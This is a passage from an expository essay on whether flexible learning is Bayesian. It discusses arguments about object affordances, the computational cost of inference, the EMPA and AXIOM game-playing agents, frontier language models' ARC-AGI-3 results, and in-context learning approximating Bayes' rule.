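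*How Organisms Come to Know the World* (Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman, 2022) makes the stronger claim that no algorithm could do what the person with the paint tin does. A screwdriver can turn screws, open a tin, wedge a door or scrape putty off a window. The paper argues that nobody could complete this list, because an object's uses depend on the user's goals, abilities and surroundings, which keep changing. The number of uses is therefore indefinite, though not necessarily infinite.

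They add that one use of an object doesn't imply another. An engine block can serve as a paperweight, for example, but that doesn't imply that its corners can crack coconuts. They say an algorithm can only deduce consequences from the categories its designers gave it. A Bayesian algorithm that learned which engine blocks make the best paperweights would never discover that they can crack coconuts, because it would have no prior for that use. They conclude that algorithms can't improvise with objects as organisms do, and that artificial general intelligence is impossible on ordinary computers.

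A hypothesis space can contain uses that nobody has thought of, as long as some procedure can construct them. For example, a short rule generates every whole number, though nobody can list them all, and AIXI's prior covers every computable environment without anyone having listed them. The conclusion therefore doesn't follow from the premise that nobody can list every use.

A model that composes hypotheses from parts can derive each use of an object from the object's properties, so it doesn't have to infer one use from another. Suppose the model represents the shapes and stiffness of objects and how levers work, and the task is to pry the lid off a tin. If the tip of a screwdriver catches the lid half a centimetre beyond the rim, and a hand pushes the handle 20 cm from the rim, the force on the lid is 40 times the force of the hand. A coin gripped 2 cm from the rim would multiply the force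 only by 4. The model can infer that the screwdriver is the better tool without having stored "opens tins" among its uses.

Roli and colleagues concede that a program could discover how to crack a coconut with an engine block if it knew that the block had hard, sharp corners, that such corners break breakable things, and that coconuts are breakable. But they say this wouldn't count as finding a new use, because the use was already implicit in what the program knew. By that standard, no success by a program could count against their claim. A theorem is also implicit in its axioms, and people still call proving it a discovery.

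Their comparison with Lego is more persuasive. Lego bricks allow a vast number of combinations, but someone with sticky tape and a cutter can join and reshape them in ways their design didn't allow for. Similarly, a model that represents only shape and stiffness can't work out that a screwdriver would complete an electrical circuit until it acquires the idea of conductivity. This is a real limit on composition, the same one Fodor identified for basic concepts. To set organisms apart, Roli and colleagues would have to show that organisms don't have this limit. They point to mathematicians' insights and to crows that solve problems with several tools in sequence. These examples show that people and animals improvise, but not that improvising is something other than computation.

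They also consider a robot that tries to open coconuts by moving at random. It might tip over the engine block, but it couldn't tell that this was progress, because the steps of a solution often have value only in combination. Suppose a solution takes four steps and each random move has a 1% chance of being right. A robot that learns only whether a whole sequence worked would need about 100 million attempts, whereas one that could recognise each correct step would need about 400 moves. The argument is sound for blind search, but a person levering a lid can feel one side come loose, and a model that predicts such intermediate effects gives a robot the same kind of guidance.

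They also argue that things matter to organisms because organisms have to maintain themselves, while a program pursues goals its designers chose. Even if they are right, this doesn't affect whether a program that already has the goal of opening a tin could find a new way to do it. In the podcast episode *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (Brain Inspired, 2026), Jaeger still treats the ability to judge which problems are worth solving as a basic difference between organisms and AI.

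In *Laying down a forking path*, Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer argue more cautiously that the variables that describe an organism, and the laws that govern them, can change over its life, whereas the free-energy principle assumes a system that settles into a steady state. They call this a tension in the current theory and don't claim to have proved that it can't be resolved.

### Radical uncertainty

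Some social scientists use the term *radical uncertainty* for situations in which people can't assign probabilities because they don't know what the possibilities are. The economist John Kay gives the example of the wheel. Nobody could have assigned a probability to its invention before someone had thought of it. Conviction narrative theory, the subject of an exchange in the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, holds that people facing such uncertainty rely on stories they find convincing.

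A commentary from the active-inference side replied that this is still a Bayesian inference problem. It distinguished three kinds of uncertainty. The person with the paint tin might be unsure about a hidden state (whether the lid is stuck), a parameter of the model (how much force a rusty lid needs) or the model's structure (whether the lid lifts or unscrews). The commentary treated radical uncertainty as uncertainty about structure. It called structure learning a "partly solved problem", citing Bayesian model reduction and Bayesian nonparametrics.

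Both methods are only a partial answer. They can help someone decide whether a lid lifts or unscrews, but neither explains how someone thinks of a wheel when their model contains nothing like it.

The commentary also cited a theorem which, as interpreted there, guarantees that for any choices and any measure of cost, some prior makes those choices optimal. This lets a Bayesian describe decisions that look irrational. But if a suitable prior always exists, finding one is no evidence that a person reached a decision by Bayesian inference. Bowers and Davis raised the same worry about priors chosen after the fact.

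Another objection was that realistic models are too large for any brain or computer to handle. The commentary replied that variational methods turn an impossible sum into a manageable optimisation problem, and that people are proof that such inference is possible. People do cope with realistic situations, but that proves the point only if they do so by Bayesian inference, which the critics doubt.

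### The cost of inference

Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij, in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, deny that approximation solves the problem of size. They consider a learner that has some observations, a set of hypotheses that can each be true or false, and a network of probabilistic links among them. To find the most probable explanation, the learner has to find the most probable combination of true and false hypotheses. Ten hypotheses about the stuck lid allow 1,024 combinations, 30 allow about a billion, and 100 allow more than 10^30.

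The task is *NP-hard*. This means that, unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false, no method can solve every case in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size, even if it avoids checking every combination. Finding a combination whose probability is close to the maximum is also NP-hard, as is finding one whose probability exceeds a chosen threshold, for any threshold between 0 and 1.

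Modellers often find that their approximations run quickly and work well. Kwisthout and colleagues say this is because the approximations succeed on a limited range of problems, while the theories they are meant to support apply to a much wider range. The hardness results concern the hardest cases, so they don't show that any particular everyday problem is hard.

These results also apply to predictive processing, even though it passes on only prediction errors. Calculating an error is easy, but making the prediction and revising beliefs to explain the error are both NP-hard in general, and revising beliefs can be hard however small the error is. Both tasks remain NP-hard even if every variable is binary and each level has just one variable to predict and one hypothesis variable, because the network between them can still be complicated.

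Variational methods are fast because they restrict the form a belief can take, but this restriction can make the answer wrong. Suppose a lid is stuck because of either rust or dried paint, never both, and the two are equally probable. A common approximation treats the two causes as independent. If it assigned 50% to each, it would also assign 25% to both together and 25% to neither, and free energy would be infinite because those cases are impossible. The approximation with the lowest free energy assigns 100% to one cause and 0% to the other, and which cause it favors is arbitrary. This removes the uncertainty that would have given a person reason to look more closely.

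Restrictions on the model itself can make exact inference feasible. One concerns *treewidth*, a measure of how tangled the links in a network are. A network that branches like a tree has a treewidth of 1, and one in which everything is linked to everything else has a very high treewidth. Kwisthout (2016), in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks*, notes that exact inference is tractable if both the treewidth and the number of values per variable are limited. If there are also few hypotheses to compare, the work grows roughly in proportion to

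c^t × n

where c is the number of values per variable, t is the treewidth and n is the number of variables. With 100 two-valued variables and a treewidth of 3, this comes to 800. With a treewidth of 30, it comes to about 100 billion. Finding the single best explanation can also be feasible with many hypotheses, if one explanation is much more probable than the rest and the network is simple enough. To choose what to observe or do, the agent must also have few options. Less is known about which restrictions make approximate inference feasible when exact inference isn't.

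Kwisthout and colleagues want modellers to state which restrictions they assume and show that these are enough to make inference tractable, but they don't reject Bayesian models of the mind. Nobody has yet established whether the brain's models meet such restrictions, because it isn't clear how a property such as treewidth would show up in measurements of neurons.

The restrictions also bring back the frame problem, because in a network with few links, someone or something has already decided that most things have no direct bearing on one another. Fodor thought that parts of the mind could work quickly because they consult only a limited store of information, but Reynolds points out that predictive processing allows beliefs at many levels to influence one another. A mind could still limit the computation inference takes by building a small model for the task, with a lid, a rim and a lever,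 and trying another if the lid doesn't move. But it would need a quick way to choose which model to try, and it would sometimes choose badly.

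## Learning video games with an explicit world model

In a video game, only the things on the screen and a few keys can matter, so it is easier to decide what is relevant. A new player still has to work out which shapes are dangerous, what wins the game and what to try first. People usually manage this within minutes. Deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error which actions bring reward, has often needed hundreds of thousands of moves or more. Two Bayesian agents, EMPA and AXIOM, learn much faster by building an explicit model of each game, but they start with strong assumptions about objects. People also rely heavily on similar assumptions, as redrawing a simple game shows.

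### A game redrawn to hide what things are

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) built a browser game in which a character climbs ladders, avoids spikes and an angry pink creature, fetches a key and takes it to a door. They redrew the game in several ways without changing its layout, rules or shortest route. Each version had 120 new players, who knew to finish quickly but did not know the goal.

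| What the drawing hid | Average time | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 minutes | 3.3 |
| What each object is (plain blocks of colour) | 4.3 minutes | 11.1 |
| What each object is (misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes) | 6.1 minutes | 13.7 |
| Which surfaces can be walked on or climbed | 4.7 minutes | 10.7 |
| Which surfaces can be walked on or climbed, and which are alike | 7.6 minutes | 14.8 |
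| What each object is, and which blocks are objects at all | 7.7 minutes | 20.2 |
| All of these | 20 minutes | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. When both were plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players did. Other changes mattered less. Players took about 3 minutes when gravity pulled sideways or the arrow keys worked in reverse, and 3.6 minutes when ladders needed an unusual sequence of keys. The 20-minute average with everything hidden may understate the difficulty, because so many people gave up that the researchers had to raise the pay.

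Dubey and colleagues conclude that the most important prior is that distinct-looking things are worth investigating, followed by the prior that things that look alike behave alike. This ranking is less certain than the overall effect, because both of the game versions it is based on also hid something else. Hiding which blocks were objects added 3.4 minutes to a version that already hid what the objects were. Hiding similarity added 2.9 minutes to a version that already hid which surfaces were usable, and hiding the usable surfaces alone had added 2.9 minutes to the original. Judged by the time each added, these priors are about equally important.

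To check whether the redrawn games were simply harder to see, the researchers gave smaller versions to a reinforcement-learning agent that seeks out what it can't yet predict. Its learning time barely changed when they hid what objects were, which blocks were objects or which surfaces were usable. It needed about twice as many moves when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because its neural network is built to process similar patches of an image in similar ways, which is a prior too.

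Knowledge of how things look doesn't explain all of the human advantage. In a simpler game from the same study, people made about 3,000 inputs a minute, so 20 minutes of play would be about 60,000 inputs, while the agent needed about 4 million to finish the game. Players who couldn't recognise anything still knew that things fall and that the left arrow moves a character left. They could also remember where they had died, and many said that memorising the game was the only way to finish it.

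The same priors can stop people from exploring. In another small game, 30 people saw a robot and a princess, assumed that the princess was the goal and walked straight to her, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward because it found rewards hidden in the empty space. The players resembled the adults who avoided every black block after one loss.

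### EMPA infers a theory of each game

Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, built EMPA, the Exploring, Modeling and Planning Agent. Each of EMPA's hypotheses is a short program that describes a whole game by specifying how each class of object moves, what happens when two classes touch, and what wins or loses the game. With ten classes of object there are more than 3.6 × 10^37 possible games, so identifying one takes about 125 bits, compared with 6.3 bits for the three-ball game.

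The hypothesis space is large, but its designers restricted it in useful ways:

- EMPA receives a list of objects, their positions and their collisions, so it doesn't have to find objects in an image.
- It knows which object it controls and which objects are walls.
- Objects affect one another only by touching, and every object in a class behaves alike.
- The same collision always has the same effect, unless the effect depends on something the player's character has, such as a key.
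- A game ends when the number of objects of some class falls to zero.

EMPA begins a new game by waiting for 15 steps and watching how things move. It gives every possible theory the same prior, so only the likelihood separates them. If a theory predicts a collision correctly, its likelihood for that step is 1 − ε, and otherwise it is ε, a small number. Suppose ε is 0.01, and EMPA is deciding whether its character destroys blue blocks or pushes them. If the character touches a blue block and the block vanishes, the odds that it destroys them rise from even to 99 to 1. EMPA then keeps only the best rule for that pair of classes. If a later collision breaks the rule, EMPA adds the simplest condition that explains the exception, such as the character needing a key to open a door.

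These assumptions also make exploration simple. One collision reveals most of what there is to know about a pair of classes, so EMPA plans to bring about every kind of collision it hasn't seen. Ten classes form only 45 pairs, so a few dozen well-chosen collisions can rule out nearly all of the 10^37 theories. When the character picks something up, its collisions become worth testing again. EMPA also tries to remove every object of a given class, in case that wins the game.

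EMPA chooses its moves by using its best theory to simulate possible futures, at first searching up to 1,000 states at a time. The planner scores partial progress. If the theory is that collecting all the diamonds wins, each diamond collected and each step towards one adds to the score. EMPA follows the plan until the game departs from its predictions in a way that matters, and then plans again.

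The test used 90 games, 27 of them original designs and the rest variants. Seventeen of the originals came from an outside competition for game-playing programs. The 300 human participants played six games each, with every object drawn as a plain coloured block, so they too had to discover what things were. Tsividis and colleagues scored each player by

efficiency = (levels completed / levels in the game) × (levels completed / steps taken)

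A player who completes all five levels of a game in 1,000 steps scores 0.005, about 1,600 times as much as one who completes two of the five in 250,000 steps.

EMPA did better than people on roughly two-thirds of the games and worse on a third. On 79 of the 90 games, its efficiency was within a factor of ten of theirs. DDQN, a standard deep reinforcement-learning agent, was over 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and over 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In a game where the player must fetch a key and reach an exit while avoiding fast creatures, both people and EMPA could finish all the levels within 500 steps. DDQN took 100,000 steps to win four levels and hadn't reached the fifth after a million. Rainbow, an improved relative of DDQN, did no better on average.

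EMPA also behaved like people in some respects. It headed directly for objects it hadn't touched, and it learned to avoid deadly ones after a handful of encounters, whereas DDQN typically needed hundreds or thousands. But it sometimes kept searching for other ways to win after finding one, because nothing in its model specified that games almost always have only one.

The efficiency score counts moves, not time. The games waited while EMPA chose each move, and it had up to 24 hours per game. For people, the games kept running whether or not they pressed a key. The comparison with deep learning is also uneven, since DDQN worked from images and had no assumptions equivalent to EMPA's. Tsividis and colleagues say they included DDQN to measure how much human-like knowledge is worth, not as a rival account of how people learn.

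The most important limitation is that EMPA's hypothesis space always contained something close to the true theory. The games are programs in a special description language, and EMPA's hypotheses are programs in a subset of that language. The hypothesis space suited even the 17 competition games very well, though other people designed them. Tsividis and colleagues leave open whether the approach would work as well in environments that match the agent's hypotheses less closely.

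### AXIOM builds its objects from pixels

AXIOM, which researchers at the company VERSES and several universities described in 2025, has to find the objects for itself. It uses four *mixture models*, each of which explains data as coming from one of several components:

- One groups pixels into objects, each with a position, a colour, a width and a height.
- One sorts objects into types by colour and shape.
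- One holds a stock of simple motions, such as falling or moving left, that all objects share.
- One predicts an object's next motion and the next reward from its type, position and speed, the nearest object and the agent's action.

This design assumes that a game scene consists of at most 32 compact objects, which move along paths made of straight segments and respond mainly to whatever is closest. These assumptions let AXIOM generalise from very little data. Once it has seen an object move one pixel to the right, it can apply that motion anywhere on the screen.

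With each new frame, AXIOM checks how well its existing components predict the observation. If an empty component would predict it better than the best existing one, even after a preset penalty for adding components, AXIOM adds a new one. This rule is a deterministic version of the Chinese restaurant process with a limit on the number of components. It makes the model grow quickly at first, because a single surprising event can get its own component.

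Every 500 frames, AXIOM uses Bayesian model reduction to look for components of the fourth model that it can merge. Suppose it has lost points once when a ball reached the bottom left of the screen and once when a ball reached the bottom right. It starts with a separate component for each event. If one broad component predicts rewards and motions at least as well, AXIOM merges the two and then predicts a loss of points wherever a ball reaches the bottom. To choose an action, AXIOM simulates up to 512 plans of 32 moves and scores each by its expected reward plus a tenth of its information gain.

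The developers compared AXIOM with two deep-learning agents on ten games of their own. BBF learns directly which actions bring reward, while DreamerV3 learns a neural-network model of the game and uses it to improve its play. These are the average total rewards over 10,000 steps, with three variants of AXIOM on the right:

| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | No information gain | No merging | Preset contact distance |
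|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 | −71 | −87 | −76 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 | 8 | 8 | 34 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 | −7 | −34 | −18 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 | −32 | −67 | −22 |
| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 | 190 | 165 | 234 |
| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 | 200 | 141 | 209 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 | 207 | 45 | 189 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 | 216 | 48 | 231 |
| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 | 181 | 197 | 192 |
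| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 | −43 | −45 | −38 |

AXIOM had the highest average of the three agents on six games, tied for the highest on two, and came last on Cross and Drive. *AXIOM* describes the agent's reward as higher or on par in every game, which overstates its result on Drive, where BBF's lead was larger than the usual variation between runs. On Cross, AXIOM's runs varied widely. Its large wins on Gold and Hunt are much less likely to be due to chance. The other agents improved with more play on the games where they had seemed to do no better than random, so the table measures how fast the agents learn, not how well they could eventually play.

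The company that developed AXIOM also designed the games and the comparison, which gave it many chances to favour its own product, even unintentionally. In each game, the player controls one object, and the other objects follow smooth paths and seldom interact, which matches AXIOM's assumptions. AXIOM also received every frame at full resolution, while the other agents received smaller versions, in line with their published settings. EMPA's developers also ran their own comparison, but they took many of their games from elsewhere and tested people on all of them. AXIOM's developers designed their games so that people could learn them within minutes, but their main comparison is only with other programs. They left more complex games, such as Atari and Minecraft, for later work.

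AXIOM can also handle some changes during a game. When the developers changed the shapes of objects halfway through Explode, it still recognised them. When they changed the colours, it treated the objects as new types and had to relearn how they moved, so its score dipped and then recovered. The developers could prevent the dip by setting AXIOM in advance to identify objects by shape alone. The prior that similar-looking objects behave alike is therefore useful only if the model compares the features that matter.

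### A model that starts without objects

Several of the same researchers also gave an agent far fewer assumptions about its world. In *Gradient-Free De Novo Learning*, the agent plays a small arcade game on a grid of 12 by 9 pixels. It moves a paddle to bounce a ball at rows of targets while avoiding falling bombs. Only the central targets earn a reward. The agent starts without any concept of a ball or a paddle, or even of which pixels are next to each other.

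The agent learns in three phases. It first watches 10,000 frames of random play and groups pixels that tend to change together. It then watches random games of 100 frames that include a reward, keeps only the situations that lead to or follow from a reward within 32 steps, and discards moves that incur a loss. It continues until it has found 64 rewarding situations that can all be reached from one another, which took about 170 games. Finally, it starts to play, always taking the shortest known route to the next reward, and keeps adding to its model.

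The agent played perfectly from its first game, with 11 rewards and no losses in each of 50 games of 200 frames. It needed only about 1,000 of the game's 258,552 possible transitions between situations. But its first two phases had already used about 27,000 frames, counting only the random games that contained a reward. When the researchers ended the second phase at 32 rewarding situations instead of 64, the agent began to miss the ball after about 200 frames.

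This agent learns each transition separately, so unlike AXIOM, it can't infer from seeing the ball move right in one place that the ball could do so elsewhere. The researchers acknowledge that the method needs to see all the allowable transitions and may generalise poorly from sparse data. Someone also has to specify which outcomes are rewards and which are losses. Because the method looks for cycles that lead from one reward to the next, the researchers think it very unlikely to learn chess, which ends at checkmate. They report no comparison with people or with deep reinforcement learning.

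### Where the speed comes from

The comparisons with deep learning can't separate the effect of Bayesian inference from that of the built-in assumptions, because the deep learning agents had neither. A direct test would be to give the same assumptions to a learner that doesn't use Bayes' rule. Until that is done, the best evidence comes from the variants of each agent.

When EMPA learns the rules of interaction, Bayes' rule mostly eliminates theories that made a wrong prediction, because all theories start out equally probable and one collision is nearly decisive. A program that did this without probabilities would probably learn these rules almost as fast. Probabilities matter more for objects that move at random, because no single movement can show how they behave.

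Accurate inference also wasn't enough. When Tsividis and colleagues replaced EMPA's planned exploration with random actions, EMPA failed about as often as DDQN on their games, although it still inferred rules the same way. EMPA also failed in some games without its rules for recognising partial progress. Exploring efficiently and recognising progress both depend on assumptions about objects. For example, planning to touch every kind of object once is a good strategy only where contact is what matters and its effects are consistent.

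Curiosity helped AXIOM less. Its average score rose on eight of the ten games when the developers removed information gain, though often by less than the variation between runs. They explain that curiosity led AXIOM into informative situations where it lost points, and the scores include all the points it lost while learning. Curiosity did help on Bounce. Building in more knowledge improved scores more reliably. When the developers set by hand the distance at which objects interact, instead of having AXIOM learn it, the average score rose on nine of the ten games.

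Results from an earlier agent suggest that active inference doesn't make learning much faster without such assumptions. In *Deep active inference agents using Monte-Carlo methods*, Fountas, Mediano and colleagues (2020) combined expected free energy with ordinary neural networks and trained the agent to sort shapes by moving them across a screen. It explored more than an agent that only maximised reward, but collected about as much reward.

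Merging is the clearest case of a Bayesian method making a large difference. Without it, AXIOM's score fell from 190 to 45 on Gold and from 206 to 48 on Hunt, because it could no longer turn single events into general rules about where rewards and dangers are. Its lead over the better of the two deep-learning agents shrank from 211 points to 66 on Gold and from 200 to 42 on Hunt, so merging accounts for most of the lead on these games. Without merging, AXIOM still kept more than half its lead on Explode and Fruits, and its average score was higher on four other games. Merging also relies on the built-in assumptions, because AXIOM can only recognise two events as alike by features such as the types and positions of the objects involved.

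Assumptions that suit games made of objects therefore probably explain much of the fast learning, and most of EMPA's. Bayesian methods help an agent use those assumptions by identifying which rules fit, what is still untested, and when several events are instances of one rule. With assumptions that fit this well, an explicit model can learn unfamiliar games in about as few moves as people do, as EMPA did.

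People, however, develop their assumptions in early childhood rather than getting them from a game's designer. Dubey and colleagues note that infants expect objects to move as connected wholes by about two months, group things by similarity at three to five months, and recognise individual objects quickly only at 18 to 24 months. AXIOM's developers describe its hand-built priors as its main limitation and hope that later versions will infer them from data. Tsividis and colleagues also leave open how much of this knowledge a machine could learn from experience alone.

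## Large pretrained models in games they have never seen

EMPA and AXIOM learned games quickly because their designers gave them suitable assumptions about objects, whereas large pretrained models get their assumptions from training. Developers train a neural network on enormous amounts of text, code and images, mostly to predict what comes next, and then train it further to reason and carry out tasks. They don't give it an explicit prior or a list of hypotheses. Yet during 2026 these models went from failing almost completely at unfamiliar games to finishing them in fewer moves than a typical successful player. Whether this supports the Bayesian view depends on what the networks learned to do in training.

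### Games without instructions

The games come from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark launched in March 2026 and described in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The controls are at most five keys, an undo key and mouse clicks on cells. Players must work out what the controls do, what the shapes are and what counts as winning. Nothing changes between turns, so reflexes don't matter. The first level is easy enough that random moves sometimes finish it, and later levels combine what players learned in earlier ones.

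The games draw only on knowledge that people acquire very early, such as that objects persist and collide, things fall and bounce, and some objects pursue goals. The designers ruled out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". Players are therefore in much the same position as those who played Dubey and colleagues' game with plain blocks of colour. The 110 private games are harder than the 25 public ones and deliberately different from them.

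Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. The foundation's report that people can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people solved each one, not that most people could.

The benchmark scores efficiency as well as success. For each level that a model finishes, the score is

(baseline moves / model's moves)²

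The baseline is roughly the median number of moves among the people who finished that level. If the baseline is 10 moves, a model that takes 10 scores 100%, and one that takes 20 scores 25%. The foundation stops a model at five times the baseline, where the score would be 4%. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, a model that matches the baseline on the first three and then gets stuck scores 40%. Beating the baseline earns a small bonus, but this can't make up for unfinished levels. Only moves in the game count, so thinking longer between them doesn't lower a model's score.

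### From under 1% to 100%

At launch, the best model scored 0.5%. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were still below that in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Scores then rose quickly, as ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and its *Results* record. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports the latest comparison between the standard setup and one adapted to each developer's models:

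| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had earlier reported that Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup. ARC Prize doesn't say which setup produced the 97.7%, but it is too high to be the standard score.

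Smaller systems have also done well. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent built on an open model that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-3 competition. The agent ran for nine hours on one graphics processor, without internet access.

### What a model can remember between moves

The two setups differ in what a model can carry from one move to the next. In the standard setup, it keeps only the notes it chooses to write. ARC Prize explains that the adapted setup uses the developer's own methods for managing a long conversation. For GPT-6 Astra, these methods kept the model's private reasoning between moves and summarised the conversation when it grew too long.

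OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI kept the model's reasoning between moves and summarised old messages instead of dropping them. The model also wrote only about a sixth as much. The setup in use in July 2026 had deleted the reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. A single frame has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold at most 42 frames.

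Bayes' rule helps to explain the improvement. A learner needs to keep either its posterior or its observations, but not both. The posterior already contains what the observations imply about the learner's hypotheses, and the learner can recompute it if it still has the observations. The July setup discarded the model's conclusions at every move and, in long games, some of the observations as well.

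GPT-6 Astra's results fit this explanation. In the adapted setup, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every level of reasoning effort, from none to the maximum. In the standard setup, it scored between 17.5% and 62.7%. The gap therefore seems to reflect memory more than the ability to work out rules. ARC Prize still reports the standard score because it compares all models under the same conditions, and because a general intelligence should be able to decide for itself what to write down. But people remember what they were thinking a minute ago, so the adapted setup is closer to the conditions of the human test.

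Extra software can supply strategies as well as memory. Researchers built such software around three of the public games and then tried it on the rest. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The adapted setup adds no strategies for particular games, so a model that succeeds in it has to form its own hypotheses about the rules.

### How the models explore

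GPT-6 Astra's notes show some of these hypotheses. It invented a shorthand for each game to record where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make in what order. In one game, it noted the lengths of several mechanisms and planned to extend one, retract another and then shorten the first.

Astra went further when ARC Prize let it run code. In a maze with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then added rules for combat and a model of moving patrols. It also wrote a program to compare its predictions with what happened. Gelman and Shalizi recommend this kind of check, which the three-ball agent lacked.

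Other developers have built this procedure into the software around a model. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against the record of play and use it to plan. EMPA's theories are also programs, but these models use general programming languages, which can express far more hypotheses. The 99% in the title is somewhat inflated, because the researchers used another model to rerun games that scored below 80 and kept the better result.

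Frieder's agent tests its guesses a few moves at a time and keeps files of confirmed rules and rejected hypotheses. It doesn't need to assign a probability to each hypothesis, because ARC-AGI-3's games are deterministic and a single contradiction eliminates an exact rule. High scores are therefore good evidence that a model can generate the right hypotheses and find observations that distinguish between them, but weak evidence that it weighs uncertain evidence correctly.

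In the adapted setup and at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Once a model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do, although ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after models could solve the games. ARC Prize doesn't report whether the models' exploratory moves were the most informative ones available, which would be a more direct test of curiosity.

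### How a network can learn to predict like a Bayesian

A network can learn to approximate Bayesian inference without anyone programming it to. Suppose it trains on millions of short records of coin tosses, each from a different coin, and the coins' chances of heads are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the network's connections to improve its prediction of the next toss.

About a quarter of the records begin with three heads, and about a fifth begin with four. So among those that begin with three, four fifths continue with another head, and the network does best if it predicts heads with a probability of 0.8. A Bayesian with a flat prior gives the same answer. After k heads in n tosses, the probability of heads is

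(k + 1) / (n + 2)

The network behaves as if it had this prior because the mix of coins in its training data determines which predictions do best. A different mix would produce a different prior. If 90% of the coins were fair and 10% had two heads, the best estimate of the probability that the next flip is heads would be 0.74 after three heads in a row and 0.996 after ten.

The connections don't change when the trained network encounters a new coin. The network learns about that coin only from the tosses it is shown, which is called *in-context learning*. In a language model, the context is the conversation so far. The connections encode something like a prior, and the network's activity in response to the context encodes something like a posterior.

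This works only if the network is large enough, trains for long enough and is then tested on coins like those in its training. After heads, tails, heads, tails, heads, a person might expect tails. Training only on the coins above would not teach a network to continue the pattern, because none of those coins alternated.

Several experiments support the theory. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, trained recurrent networks on many prediction and gambling tasks for which they could calculate the Bayesian solution. The networks' behaviour matched this solution almost exactly, and their internal states had a similar structure. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) found in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* that small transformers, the type of network behind language models, closely matched the exact posterior on tasks with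 too many possible versions to memorise.

In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2025) used the same principle to give a network a chosen prior. They drew artificial languages from the prior of a Bayesian model and trained a network to learn them quickly. The network could then learn new artificial languages from a few examples, much as the Bayesian model does, and could also learn from millions of words of English.

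These networks were all trained on tasks that researchers designed for the purpose. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) tested ordinary language models on coin flips. The models often started with a poor prior, but with enough flips in their context they updated roughly as Bayes' rule requires.

### Where the predictions are inconsistent

Bayesian predictions have to be consistent with one another. Take the flat prior again. After three heads, the learner gives another head a probability of 0.8. If heads comes up, its next prediction will be 5/6, and if tails comes up, it will be 4/6. The average of these, weighted by how probable the learner thinks each outcome is, must equal its present prediction:

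0.8 × 5/6 + 0.2 × 4/6 = 0.8

Statisticians call this the *martingale property*. If a learner would instead move to 0.9 after heads and 0.7 after tails, the average would be 0.86. Before seeing the next flip, the learner would already expect its prediction to rise, and no prior over coins could produce that.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, ran this test on several language models and found violations. The models' uncertainty also did not shrink with more data the way a Bayesian's would. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. The models date from 2023 or earlier, so current ones may do better, but the result rules out the idea that training on text automatically produces exact Bayesian inference. *LLMs are Bayesian, in Expectation, not in Realization* (2025) traces such violations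 to how transformers track word order. A Bayesian should draw the same conclusion from the same coin tosses in any order, and the paper argues that the models come close to Bayesian inference when one averages over many orders.

Some departures from Bayesian inference are useful. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), Raventós, Paul and colleagues trained transformers to infer a linear relationship from examples. Those trained on few relationships treated every new one as if it were in the training set, just as a Bayesian would if their prior covered only that set. Transformers trained on a diverse enough set could also learn relationships that it didn't contain. This departs from Bayesian inference with a prior limited to the training set, but it is close to what a Bayesian with a broader, smoother prior would do.

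That result matters for the objection that a prior fixes in advance what a learner can consider. A network's effective hypothesis space can extend beyond the tasks it trained on, and nobody has to specify the hypotheses. The space still has limits, which are hard to find because they depend on billions of connections.

ARC-AGI-3's results are therefore evidence against the version of the Bayesian view in which flexible behaviour requires an explicit model with priors and posteriors as separate parts. The results are compatible with the weaker claim that flexible learners behave approximately as Bayesians, but don't strongly support it, because a learner can work out a deterministic game by eliminating rules that contradict its observations.

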